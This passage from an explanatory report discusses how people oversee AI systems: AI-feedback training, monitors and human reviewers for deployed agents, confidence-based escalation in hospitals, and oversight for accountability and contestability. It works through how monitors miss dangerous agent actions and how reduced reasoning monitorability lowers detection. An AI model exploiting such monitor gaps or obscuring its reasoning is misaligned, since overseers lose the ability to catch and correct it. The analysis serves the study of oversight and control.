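Developers can also hand much of the judging to another AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an evaluating model rates outputs according to a "constitution", a set of rules written by people. The evaluator replaces or supplements human raters. People still have to write the rules and check that the evaluator applies them as intended, but only the checking requires them to spot errors in particular answers. The method works even when the evaluator and the model in training start out as copies of the same model, though two such models may miss the same errors.

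For deployed systems, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action when an agent carries out long sequences of them. It recommends batch review, help from AI, and human decisions at set points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects automated filters to handle the early stages of controlling untrusted agents, and people to confirm any costly action taken in response to a flag.

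Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a week, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor flags 90 of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers therefore see about 10,100 flagged actions, fewer than one in 100 of them dangerous. If they recognise 70% of the 90 dangerous actions flagged, they stop 63 of the original 100.

The other ten dangerous actions never reach the reviewers, so even perfect reviewers could stop only 90 a week. Auditing a random 1% of the unflagged actions would nearly double the reviewers' work, and the sample would contain a dangerous action only about once every ten weeks. The formula for a reviewer working with a critic applies here too, except that someone reading a critique can still look for other flaws in the same program, while usually nobody checks an action after the monitor passes it.

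That limit depends on what the monitor can see. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and monitorability is how well they can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased. If such a decrease cut the number of dangerous actions flagged in the example from 90 to 60, the same reviewers would stop 42 instead of 63. They would also see fewer dangerous actions in the queue, and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

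AISI points out further difficulties for the people who judge flagged cases. Staying attentive is hard when nearly everything they see is harmless. They may not know the code they are reviewing, and the organisation may have to hide sensitive material from them. Their judgement is needed most for the most disruptive responses. A monitor could automatically pause a suspicious action or have a more trusted model repeat it, so a plan that makes good use of these less disruptive responses depends less on reviewers.

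Other plans escalate cases when the AI's confidence is low. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose and test a rule for when to escalate. They had 16 agent systems answer questions about 750 hospital cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A rule accepted each answer or sent it to a clinician, depending on the system's stated confidence. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule that would reach 76% reliability, then checked it on cases they hadn't used to choose it.

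GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people needed to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a system will require in a hospital. At 76% reliability, almost a quarter of the audits could still be wrong. The calculation also depends on how well the human reviewers perform, so a hospital that assumed its clinicians never err would get too favourable an answer.

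Helping the people who receive escalated cases can reduce accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues sent questions to people or the model according to confidence. Most of the benefit of showing people candidate answers disappeared, because the router already used the model's answer on many of the questions the model got right. On the questions the model got wrong, showing candidate answers still did harm, and the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate than when people worked unaided.

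The *Singapore Consensus* also suggests relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible if the evidence comes from tests with known answers. But if it comes from past approvals, a reviewer who accepts everything gives the agent a perfect record, and the organisation then reviews its work even less.

The reliance findings weaken these plans where a person has to confirm a flag, but they do not apply to the monitor's own checking. The larger risk is that the monitor misses a dangerous action, and assessing that risk requires a different kind of evidence. An organisation could plant dangerous actions at the start of the process, then count how many the monitor flags and how many of those the reviewers stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that researchers have set out how to argue that such controls make a possibly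 misaligned AI safe to deploy, but that nobody has demonstrated that argument in practice.

### Review for other purposes

An organisation may want a person involved even if they catch few errors, for reasons such as accountability. Punzi and colleagues explain that recruiters keep the final decision partly so that somebody answers for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition for accountability called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A caseworker with 20 seconds per claim does not meet that condition, and blaming them for a wrongful refusal would be the kind of evasion Green objects to. It would be more reasonable to hold the manager who chose the system and set the pace responsible. The law can also hold companies responsible without relying on a reviewer. *Doctrine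 as a Fixed Point* cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. The directive creates duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or its role in the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Another purpose of oversight is contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to an explanation. A rejected job applicant may see that the system misread a job title, because they know their own career better than the recruiter does. This right matters more when reviewers catch few errors. But it helps only people who learn of the decision and complain, and only if whoever hears the complaint is willing to overrule the system.

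People may also be there to use discretion. Green points out that officials sometimes need to respond to circumstances that a rule didn't anticipate. A caseworker who makes an exception for someone in hospital isn't correcting an error if the system applied the rule properly. The reliance findings still matter here, because a caseworker who is used to accepting the system's answers may stop noticing when an exception is due.

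Of the purposes of oversight, setting values depends least on a reviewer catching errors. Somebody has to decide which standard of fairness a hiring tool should meet, or how many unnecessary rereadings a hospital will accept to avoid one missed bleed. People can make these choices before a system goes into use, with time to consult and disagree, and without having to find any wrong outputs. The hospital will still need measured error rates to know the consequences of its choice.
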